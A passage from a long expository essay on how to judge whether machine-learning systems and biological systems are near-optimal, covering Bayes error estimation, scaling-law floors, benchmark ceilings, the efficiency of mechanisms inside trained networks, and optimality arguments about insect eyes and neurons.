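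The difficulty is getting the soft labels. Ishida and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and took the share of people who chose each class. Having few labellers biases the estimate downwards. If three people label an image that is a true toss-up between two classes, they all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. The image then contributes 0.25 to the error estimate on average, when it should contribute 0.5. With 50 labellers the bias is minor. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that it is at most about 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The earlier bound of 56 points was uninformative, because the optimal error with two classes can't exceed 50%.

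The bigger problem is that people's disagreement may not be the right kind of uncertainty. Ishida and colleagues divided the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals and artefacts. Each time, a Vision Transformer network had an error below the estimated Bayes error. They first suspected that the network was overfitted to the test set, so they tested it on a version without near-duplicates of training images and on another with entirely new images. Its error rose but stayed below the estimate.

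Their explanation is based on how people made the labels. The makers of CIFAR-10 found the photographs by searching the web for words such as "cat", shrank them, and asked people to remove the mistakes. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less certain. But the network also sees only the shrunken images. If it predicts the original labels almost perfectly, those images must contain nearly all the information it needs, and the labellers must have missed some of that information or made mistakes. CIFAR-10H's soft labels therefore measure people's uncertainty, which can be much higher than that of the best possible classifier.

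Ishida and colleagues then scored the network against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H responses. Its error was now equal to or slightly above the estimated Bayes error, and they concluded that the network had reached, or was about to reach, the optimum for that dataset. That conclusion holds for the error rate, but a classifier can reach this optimum just by giving the majority's answer for every image. The match is therefore little evidence of whether the network can identify the images people find ambiguous.

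Their Fashion-MNIST results show that the Bayes error depends on whose labels we use. For a two-class version, they estimated a Bayes error of 3.48% from human responses, and a simple network had an error of 3.85% on the same kind of label. However, the best network in Theisen and colleagues' table has an error of 3.09% on the original labels with all ten classes. Merging the ten classes into two can only remove mistakes, so its two-class error is at most 3.09%. The Bayes error for the original labels therefore can't be 3.48%, although that may be a good estimate for labels from the online workers who gave the responses.

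### Repairing distorted soft labels

Ushio and colleagues propose a way to correct soft labels from labellers who are too cautious or too confident. It requires only that the soft labels put the inputs in the right order and that each input also has one ordinary label from the original source. They sort the inputs by soft label, fit the best non-decreasing curve to the ordinary labels (a method known as isotonic calibration), and replace each soft label with the curve's height at that input.

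Suppose five images have soft labels of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their original labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The raw soft labels give an estimated Bayes error of 26%. The best non-decreasing fit to the original labels is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 20%. Five images are far too few for a reliable estimate, but as the number of images grows, the method converges to the true Bayes error if the soft labels put the images in the right order.

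In the experiments, calibration lowered the inflated estimate for CIFAR-10 to a far more plausible level. But the guaranteed accuracy of the estimate improves only with the cube root of the number of images. For 10,000 images, the main term in the error bound is about 4.6 percentage points times an unknown constant. The Vision Transformer's two-class error is 0.05%, so the guarantee is much too coarse to show whether that network is near-optimal.

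Ordinary calibration isn't enough, because calibrated soft labels can ignore information, like the coin forecaster that always answers 0.5. If half of all images are cats and every soft label is 0.5, the estimated Bayes error is 50%, even if the cats are easy to recognize. The same problem affects estimates for peer review. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' average scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and estimated that the Bayes error for predicting acceptance was between 6.8% and 9.6% in each year from 2017 to 2023. This is the lowest possible error for someone who knows only the average score, so someone who also reads the reviews might do better.

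The optimum also depends on which score is used. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extended the method to the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates within the two classes. If 1% of patients have a disease, labelling every patient healthy gives an error rate of 1% but a balanced error rate of 50%. For a patient with a 10% chance of being ill, the label "healthy" minimizes the ordinary error rate, but "ill" minimizes the balanced error rate because the patient is ten times as likely as average to have the disease.

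### Testing an estimator when nobody knows the answer

If the true Bayes error is unknown, how can anyone tell which estimator is best? Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, got around this by making the dataset worse in a controlled way. They replaced a fraction ρ of the labels with random ones. If there are C classes and the original Bayes error is R, the new one is

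R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R).

R is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the error s of the best known classifier. The new Bayes error must therefore lie between ρ(1 − 1/C) and s + ρ(1 − 1/C − s). For CIFAR-10, FeeBee takes s to be 0.5%. With half the labels randomised, the Bayes error must be between 45% and 45.25%, so an estimator that gives 40% or 50% is wrong. FeeBee repeats the test at many noise levels and adds up the violations of these bounds.

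Renggli and colleagues tried seven estimators on three image datasets and three text datasets. The scores run from 0, for an estimator that always stays within the limits, to 1, for a classifier that guesses at random. As lower bounds, methods based on several nearest neighbours were best or tied for best on every dataset, scoring 0.02 on MNIST, 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on a set of film-review sentences. These scores are now mostly of historical interest because they depend on older networks that converted the images and texts into features. They also reflect the most favourable settings for each method. Ushio and colleagues later used FeeBee to compare ways of calibrating soft labels. On Fashion-MNIST, isotonic calibration scored 0.002 and beta calibration, a popular alternative, scored 0.088.

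FeeBee needs a strong classifier because it uses the best known error as the upper limit on the Bayes error before any noise is added. On a set of Yelp reviews with five classes, the best known error was 27.8%, so the limits were 0 and 27.8%. One estimator got a perfect score on this dataset even though its estimates clearly failed to follow the changes in the Bayes error as noise was added.

FeeBee can expose bad estimators, but an estimator that passes its test doesn't necessarily show whether a network is near-optimal. An estimator that always reports the lower limit passes, and so does one that always reports the upper limit, even though the first implies that every mistake the best CIFAR-10 network makes is avoidable and the second implies that none of them is.

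### The constant term in scaling laws

Language models have no tablebase either, but many people believe that their optimum is roughly known, because a number that looks like it appears in a famous formula. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training compute-optimal large language models*, described the loss of a language model with N weights and D training tokens (words or pieces of words) as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

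As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving the constant E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows Hoffmann and colleagues in identifying E with the entropy of natural text, the average uncertainty about the next token that no predictor can remove. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise equates the irreducible term with the Bayes-optimal loss. If E is the Bayes-optimal loss, subtracting it from a model's loss gives the model's gap to the optimum.

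Researchers estimate E by training models of various sizes, fitting the formula to their losses, and extrapolating to infinite resources. Small changes in the measured losses can change this estimate substantially. For example, three models, each ten times larger than the last, might have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.10. A power law with E = 0.50 fits these exactly, because the losses exceed 0.50 by 2.5, 2.0 and 1.6, each 80% of the one before. If the third loss were 2.15, the estimate of E would be 1.33, so a change of 0.05 in one measurement would raise the estimate by 0.83.

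Real fits use many more models, but they still disagree. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the same formula to 240 data points and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original formula predicts a loss of about 1.92 for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. That is 0.23 above the original floor but only 0.10 above the refitted one, so correcting the fit removes more than half of the apparent gap without any change to the model.

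The formula is also an assumption. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several alternatives but notes substantial evidence for the usual one. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that one alternative, Farseer, accurately predicts the losses of models trained on program code. Two formulas can fit the same losses well and still level off at different values. Even if the usual formula is right, E is the limit for only one way of building and training models. If all the models in a series fail to use information from early in a long document, the resulting loss doesn't shrink as the models grow, so it becomes part of the estimated irreducible loss.

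*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that a trained model's loss on text is at least the entropy of that text given the same context, so the measured loss is an upper limit on the entropy. The entropy is hard to determine by other means because estimates converge extremely slowly, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

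*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sensibly uses two values for the floor. The first, 0.593 bits per byte of text, is extrapolated from public models. The second, 0.638, is the lowest loss that any of those models achieved, by Kimi-K2-Base. That model's gap to the optimum is 0.044 bits per byte with the first value and zero with the second. (These figures can't be compared with the ones above, which are per token and for different text.) *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses the lowest achieved loss as the floor only in the rare cases where curve fitting fails. That may be fine for relating losses on different datasets, which is the paper's purpose, but it makes the best model optimal by definition.

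### Benchmarks with the wrong ceiling

Even when a benchmark has an answer key, the best possible score is 100% only if the key is right. If 10 answers out of 100 are wrong, a system that solves every problem scores 90%. A system that scores 85% is then 5 points short of a perfect solver's score, rather than 15. A score above 90% would be suspicious, because the system could get it only by reproducing errors in the key.

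Faulty problems are common even in benchmarks written by experts. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and its hardest level is called Tier 4. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (2026) published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the whole collection. Not every error necessarily caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, but the errors made the best possible score on the old version uncertain. The old scores therefore did not reliably show how far a model was from the best possible score.

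Benchmarks can also make a system look closer to the limit than it is. Even when the best score has stopped rising for a while, a later model may solve problems that seemed impossible or beyond the reach of models. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of the corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two sets of problems differ slightly, but the best model at launch was about 90 points below what was achievable.

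Once models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer measure the gap that remains. A system that fails on 5% of problems like these would still have an 11% chance of solving all 43. A model can therefore saturate a benchmark and still fail often enough to matter a great deal in practice. The benchmark also covers only the kinds of problems its makers chose.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models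 from different companies.

The higher score also matters for judging optimality, however. The same network scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, so the 37 points missing from the lower score can't be blamed on the network alone. The 99.9% reflects the network and the harness together, just as Leela's accuracy in endgames reflects both its network and its search. We can't tell from either score alone how much better a different network could do with the standard harness.

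## Whether the mechanisms inside trained networks are efficient

Every score discussed so far measures a system's outputs. Two programs can produce identical outputs using very different amounts of computation, so a network with a perfect score could still be inefficient internally.

Three different programs could add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, for any n up to 1,000. The first adds them one at a time, which takes up to 999 additions. The second looks up the answer in a table of 1,000 stored sums. The third computes n(n + 1)/2. All three are always right. The formula has few parts and needs little computation. The table is also fast, but it stores 1,000 numbers that the formula can compute. If the task changes to adding up squares, though, the slow first program is the easiest to modify, because it only has to square each number before adding it. The other two need 1,000 new entries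 or a new formula.

"Efficient" therefore needs a standard, just as "near-optimal" does. The obvious candidates are using the fewest parts, doing the least computation, storing the most information per parameter (an adjustable number, usually a weight) and being the easiest to modify. The usual training loss measures none of these, so if a trained network does well on one of them, something other than its low loss must explain why.

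### Addition on a dial

The strongest case for orderly design comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around as if on a dial. On a dial with seven marks, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 wraps around to 2. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on this kind of task treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why training would arrive at this method.

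The method gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7),

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a frequency. At frequency 1, each step on the dial is a seventh of a turn, at frequency 2 it is two sevenths, and at frequency 3 three sevenths. The cosine reaches its highest value, 1, only when c is the right answer. For 5 + 4, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
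| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38 over the best wrong answer. Different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency, so when the network adds the scores, none of them stays close and the margin grows to 3.5.

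A network can compute these scores with very simple parts. Morwani and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron looks up one weight for a and another for b, adds them, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each c. Since (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st, two such neurons can multiply two numbers. If A, B and C are the angles for a, b and c, a school identity gives

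cos(A + B − C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C.

That is four products with two neurons each, so eight neurons compute the score for one frequency exactly.

### Why training would prefer circles

Weights with no tidy pattern of frequencies can also give the right answer to every sum, so accuracy alone can't explain the circles. Morwani and colleagues explain them by the margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead over the best wrong answer on any input. They compare networks whose weights have the same overall size, because otherwise a network could increase its margin just by scaling up its weights. By their measure of size, a network that divides its weights equally among the three frequencies gets the average of their scores. Its lead is 3.5/3, or about 1.17, compared with 0.38 for a network that uses only one frequency.

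They proved that this holds in general. For a dial with p marks, where p is a prime above 2, and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, every network with the largest possible margin uses a single frequency in each active neuron and includes every frequency somewhere in the network. The proof pairs a network with a weighting of the inputs that shows no other network has a larger margin, much as a feasible point of the dual problem certifies a two-layer ReLU network. An earlier theorem connects the margin to training. If the training objective penalizes large weights, the margin of the network that minimizes the objective approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

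The theorem describes the best network, which gradient descent might not find. In the experiments, however, the trained networks' margins approached the theoretical maximum, and each neuron's input weights were concentrated almost entirely at one frequency. This is a rare case where theory gives both the optimum and the mechanism, and a trained network approximately matches both.

The theorem's conditions are narrow. It assumes neurons that square their input, an unusual penalty, and a training set that contains every possible sum, so it gives no guarantee about new cases. With ReLU neurons and a standard penalty, each neuron's strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of its strength. Morwani and colleagues proved similar results for two other tasks. One is combining reorderings of objects, which is the task in one of the compact proofs discussed earlier. The other is sparse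 parity, where the answer depends on only a few of the inputs. In a maximum-margin network for sparse parity, every active neuron ignores the irrelevant inputs and gives the relevant ones weights of equal size.

An orderly mechanism isn't necessarily compact. One experiment used addition on a dial with 71 marks (addition modulo 71), which has 35 frequencies. At eight neurons per frequency, a maximum-margin network has 280 neurons and 59,640 weights, although the whole addition table has only 5,041 entries. A network with one frequency gets every sum right with eight neurons and 1,704 weights, but its margin (the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer) is about 0.004, compared with about 1.01 for the larger network. The larger network therefore has the best possible margin but uses many more parts than it needs to add correctly.

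### How much each parameter stores

Researchers can measure how well a network uses its parameters by training it on facts it can only memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. These details carry about 47 bits of information per person. They used the accuracy of a trained model's answers to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

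Models of many sizes and several architectures stored about 2 bits per parameter, or roughly one biography, excluding the name, for every 23 parameters. This took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the standard architecture stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded each weight to 8 bits and found no loss of knowledge. Since an 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits of information, they concluded that the models reached a quarter of the theoretical limit. Rounding to 4 bits lowered storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

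Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's log loss on a sequence is 204 bits, the model has stored the other 500. As the training set grew, the total stored by each model rose and then levelled off, at an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter when trained at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision. The models therefore used about 22% of the bits in their weights at 16-bit precision and 12% at 32-bit precision.

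Nobody has shown that any setting of a transformer's weights could use all the bits they occupy, so these percentages can't be read as gaps to the optimum. For single-layer networks, the simplest kind, Morris and colleagues cite classical results that put the maximum at 2 bits per parameter. A single-layer network that reached this maximum with 32-bit weights would use only 6% of its memory. The corresponding maximum for transformers is unknown. Morris and colleagues describe their own figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

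The estimates also depend on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two sets of results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses it to link a model's size to the facts it can store. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the capacity test with random labels on another family of transformers and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. Because the estimates vary this much, we can't use them to determine how close a particular network is to the best use of its weights.

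Some waste is easier to establish. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, the models stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times, as before. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. The first training set-up therefore left the models storing far less than their architecture allowed. But storing more isn't always better. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised particular passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to rely more on patterns that also help with new text.

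### Optimisers that training discovered

Engineers have spent decades designing optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks to act as optimisers and then studied how they worked. Each network received only the gradient for a weight and output the change to that weight. The researchers trained a separate network for each of four small tasks, including classifying handwritten digits. Each network beat three standard optimisers on its own task, even though they had tuned the standard ones by searching through 2,500 settings.

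The networks trained as optimisers had learned several textbook techniques. One was momentum, which carries over part of the previous step so that repeated steps in one direction build up speed. Another was clipping, which limits the step when the gradient is very large. On two of the tasks, the network also changed its step size over time on a schedule that did not depend on the gradients. In some learned optimisers, the strength of the momentum exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and their performance matched that of ordinary momentum.

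Other mechanisms were new. Like some standard optimisers, the networks took smaller steps after large gradients, but they did so differently. Large gradients pushed the network's internal state into a region where its output responded less to the gradient. The digit optimiser also used different step sizes for different layers and types of parameter, though Maheswaranathan and colleagues caution that this finding is only a correlation.

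Training rediscovered techniques that people had justified independently, which gives some reason to think that the techniques suit these problems and that training can find good mechanisms without being given them. It is weaker evidence that the whole optimiser is efficient, because the researchers recognised momentum by knowing what to look for and had no complete account of how the parts fit together. The result also depends on the training objective, which was the average loss over a whole run. On linear regression, ordinary momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run, and the learned optimiser did better because it had made faster progress earlier.

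### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Some of the best evidence against tidy mechanisms in trained networks comes from large language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of these models answer problems such as 226 − 68. The models had 6 to 70 billion parameters and no extra training in arithmetic. To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed.

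They found many neurons that each implement a rough rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Together, rules like these can produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and of these only 158 satisfies the third.

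Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these rules by disabling the neurons behind them. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, disabling all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations were important only for that operation. When the model failed, it had at least as many relevant rules to draw on as when it succeeded, but together they supported the right answer slightly less.

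This evidence counts against the idea that these models learned one general procedure for arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence that their method is inefficient. Llama 3 reads a number such as 226 as one token, so it can't apply the column method from school without first recovering the digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits separately might work differently. A network also has a fixed number of layers to produce an answer, and applying many rough rules in parallel may suit that limit better than a long sequence of exact steps. Nobody has shown that the same network could do better on all its tasks with a cleaner method.

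The contrast with modular addition is also less sharp than it looks, because each frequency on the dial is a rough rule too. Each one gives some wrong answers high scores, and the exact answer comes from adding the scores across frequencies. A rule about even numbers is a frequency on a dial with two marks. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), other researchers have observed features like those on the dial in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them part of a more complicated mechanism.

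### Unused parts

Trained networks look very wasteful if efficiency means using the fewest parts. Engineers can often prune many of a network's weights or neurons with little loss of accuracy. Similarly, the arithmetic study found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each arithmetic operation in the middle and later layers of Llama 3. The model still did well when the researchers replaced the activity of the other neurons in those layers with its average over many arithmetic problems.

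Most of those neurons presumably have other uses, since a language model has to do much more than subtract. Even in a network with only one task, removable parts may still be useful. The modular-addition network still gets every sum right when 272 of its 280 neurons are removed, leaving only the eight for one frequency. But the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer then falls from about 1.01 to 0.004, so small errors in the weights could easily change the network's answers. Extra neurons can also make training easier, as the results on very wide networks suggest. A network that can be pruned without losing accuracy is larger than that accuracy requires, but a smaller network might not have reached it in training.

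### Two networks with the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with nearly identical outputs. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of each pixel and outputting its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network does. Plotting each neuron's activity at every pixel shows how the network builds the picture.

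One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and a program then made mutated versions of the networks that generated them. After many generations, one user arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generated it into a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

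The bred network is internally symmetric from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides don't match until the final layer, and the neurons show irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the trained network only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures.

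The comparison proves that two networks can produce the same output through different mechanisms. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations can agree on everything an observer sees and still respond differently when someone changes part of the system. The difference between the skull networks has no effect on the picture unless someone modifies them, for example to turn the skull into a different face.

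This doesn't show that gradient descent is bad at building mechanisms, because the two networks were selected for different things. People on Picbreeder chose among mutated versions, so a network whose mutations gave attractive pictures was more likely to have descendants. This in effect selected for networks that were easy to modify. The trained network only had to match one fixed picture, and once it did, neither symmetry nor a movable mouth would have lowered its loss. A fairer test would reward both networks for the same thing. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a version of the breeding program evolved networks to match fixed Picbreeder images, without human choices. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target, rather than gradient descent, caused much of the disorder.

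The trained network may also look disordered because Kumar and colleagues examined single neurons, when the meaningful features could be combinations of neurons. They checked this by examining combinations and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The contrast remained, so this objection seems weak.

### From small networks to large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, then got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. That suggests separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but we can't tell from correct answers alone whether it learned a single way of adding or enough separate rules to cover both cases.

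In April 2025, GPT-4o correctly replaced chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence. This is weak evidence of a fractured mechanism. Replacing words tends to disturb the grammar, and the model changed extra words, apparently to keep the sentence natural. The test also had only three trials of each kind.

Generalizing from the circles found in modular addition is no safer. They show that training can find an elegant mechanism, but the task has perfect symmetry, a complete training set and no other task using the same neurons. A language model learns addition from scattered examples while it learns thousands of other things. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could eventually lead a network to replace separate rules with a shared one. They suggest testing this on a small scale by training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and checking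 at each stage whether it has started to use one mechanism for both sides of the face.

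## Optimality arguments in biology and comparisons between evolved and learned systems

Kumar and colleagues knew what each of their skull-drawing networks had been selected for. Biologists rarely know this about an eye or a neuron, so anyone who calls one optimal has to propose an objective and find evidence for it. In the best arguments of this kind, biologists use physics to calculate how well any eye or neuron could perform, then measure how close the real one comes.

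According to Bialek, once an optimality argument has defined "best" and "possible", it must explain why the maximum is finite by calculating a limit from the constraints. Researchers should then measure the organism's performance and compare it with that limit. The problem also has to be hard, which was his point about the spandrels. Finally, the assumption of optimality should predict other features of the organism that independent experiments can check.

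### The size of an insect's lenses

An insect's compound eye is a curved surface covered in small lenses, each of which contributes roughly one pixel to the image. On a head of radius R, a lens of width d covers an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses give finer pixels. But light of wavelength λ spreads out when it passes through a small opening, and this blurs each pixel over an angle of about λ/d. The total blur is roughly

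d/R + λ/d,

which is smallest when d = √(λR). For a head with a radius of 1 mm and light with a wavelength of 0.0005 mm, the best lens is about 0.022 mm wide and the blur is about 2.6 degrees.

In 1952, Horace Barlow tested this on insects from Cambridge's natural history museum. His survey covered 27 species of Hymenoptera (bees, wasps and ants), according to Kim's *Evolution as Explanation* (2022). Lens width grew with the square root of head size, as the formula predicts. Lens width would have grown in proportion to head size if large insects were just enlarged copies of small ones, and would have stayed constant if all the species had inherited the same lens.

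Bialek mentions that Richard Feynman later applied the formula to one species of bee and found agreement within about 10%. The comparison across species is better evidence because it tests the prediction without fitting any parameters to the insects, whereas one match could be luck and the formula ignores constant factors.

The argument assumes that sharpness is what matters. In dim light, a larger lens may be better because it catches more photons, and an insect that makes fast turns will see a blurred image however fine its pixels are. Large, slow insects that fly at noon should therefore come closest to the formula, and Bialek says that they roughly do. These exceptions are useful because they follow from the physics and we can check them. If we added them only after finding an insect that didn't fit, no evidence could count against the theory.

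### A neuron near the limit set by light

The fly's H1 neuron responds to movement across a wide field of view. In experiments by Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck, a pattern in front of the fly suddenly shifted by either 0.12 or 0.24 degrees, a difference of about a tenth of the spacing between the fly's receptors. A single response from the neuron was enough to tell the two shifts apart about 75% of the time.

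This sounds impressive, but microscopists routinely locate particles more precisely than the blur of their images by combining many pixels. We need to know how well a fly could possibly do. Light arrives as separate photons, so a receptor that counts n of them measures brightness with a fractional error of about 1/√n. If a pattern with contrast C shifts by an angle δ, the brightness at one receptor changes by a fraction of about Cδ/φ, where φ is the angular width of the blur. Squaring the ratio of signal to noise and adding up N receptors gives

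N n C² (δ/φ)².

In the experiment, C was about 0.1, each receptor detected 100 to 200 photons in the time available, and the H1 neuron combined signals from about 1,000 receptors. The expression therefore reaches one when the shift is about a thirtieth of the blur, or 0.04 degrees. A more careful calculation, based on the receptors' measured noise, puts H1 within a factor of two of the optimum for about the first 30 milliseconds of its response.

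A factor of two is a large gap by the standards of the coin experiments. If it applies to the smallest shift the neuron can detect, an ideal system could match H1 with a quarter of the receptors. But an arbitrary wiring of 1,000 receptors to a neuron would probably do far worse than H1, so the result is good evidence that something tuned the circuit to detect motion.

Flies and other insects seem to estimate speed by multiplying signals from neighbouring receptors. Potters and Bialek calculated that multiplication gives the lowest average squared error when there is enough noise, even though it makes the estimated speed quadruple when the contrast of a scene doubles. Without noise, dividing the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space gives the right speed, but division is very sensitive to noise.

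Whether a fly should multiply to estimate speed also depends on the scenes it sees. De Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues built a 187-pixel camera that imitates a patch of a fly's eye, and recorded its images and rotation during walks in the woods. For most of the recorded images, the best estimate of speed from neighbouring pixels was close to the product that insects seem to use. The fly's systematic errors are therefore what we would expect of a good estimator, although Bialek says that detailed tests against neurons' responses remain to be done.

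According to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, H1's response curve also becomes shallower when the speeds it encounters vary more and steeper when they vary less. An efficient neuron should do this, because it has only a limited range of responses to spread over the likely inputs.

### Comparison with a random design

The receptors in an insect's eye form a regular grid, while those in a human retina look much more haphazard. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, calculated how much this disorder reduces the information that receptors capture about natural scenes. They simulated 1,141 receptors, first on a regular grid and then placed completely at random over the same area. The grid always captured more information, but over a wide range of noise levels the random arrangement captured only a few per cent less.

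Two receptors are enough to see why the loss can be small. If each has a signal-to-noise ratio of s, and the correlation between their signals is r, together they capture

½ log₂[(1 + s)² − (rs)²] bits.

With s = 10, this is 3.46 bits if the signals are independent and 3.29 bits if their correlation is 0.5. Receptors that are too close together make partly redundant measurements, but these still help average out the noise.

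A retina can be near-optimal in the information it captures even if nothing tuned the positions of its receptors. Suppose the best arrangement captures 100 bits, a random one captures 97, and a real retina captures 98. The retina captures 98% of the maximum, but it is only a third of the way from random to the best. As Bauer and colleagues argue, their result explains how a disordered eye can perform so well. But by Bialek's condition about hard problems, it also means that maximising information predicts very little about where human receptors should be.

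In an insect's eye, the spacing of the receptors is tied to the size of the lenses, so disorder would give many lenses the wrong width and blur the image. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this is why insects have regular grids of receptors and humans don't.

*Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues, 2021) turns the comparison with random designs into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the system's parameters were drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. The test rejects this hypothesis if the real parameters score much better than random ones on the proposed criterion.

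One study tested whether 250 cells in the visual cortex of macaques were optimised for sparseness, which means responding strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. The study compared each cell with a million random filters and counted the cell as optimised if it scored above 95% of them. Only 12 or 13 cells should pass by chance, but 204 did. On a scale where 0 is the average for random filters and 1 is the maximum, the cells together scored 0.69.

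A system's optimality score depends heavily on the criterion. In rats, 117 retinal cells scored 0.85 when the criterion was to signal only what recent light levels don't predict. When the criterion was to transmit the current light level, the same cells did worse than random ones. In the worm *C. elegans*, the positions of 126 neurons scored above 0.9 for keeping the wiring to muscles short. But the researchers had to estimate from the same data how steeply the penalty rises with distance, so the criterion was partly fitted to the worm.

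Młynarski and colleagues warn that a more flexible criterion makes it easier to call a system optimal. If we were free to choose any criterion, we could assume that the system is optimal and work out one that makes it so. The test also shows only that a system is better than random. A macaque cell that beats 95% of random filters could still be far from the best possible filter, and with enough data even a trivial advantage becomes statistically significant.

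### Parameters that can vary without much loss

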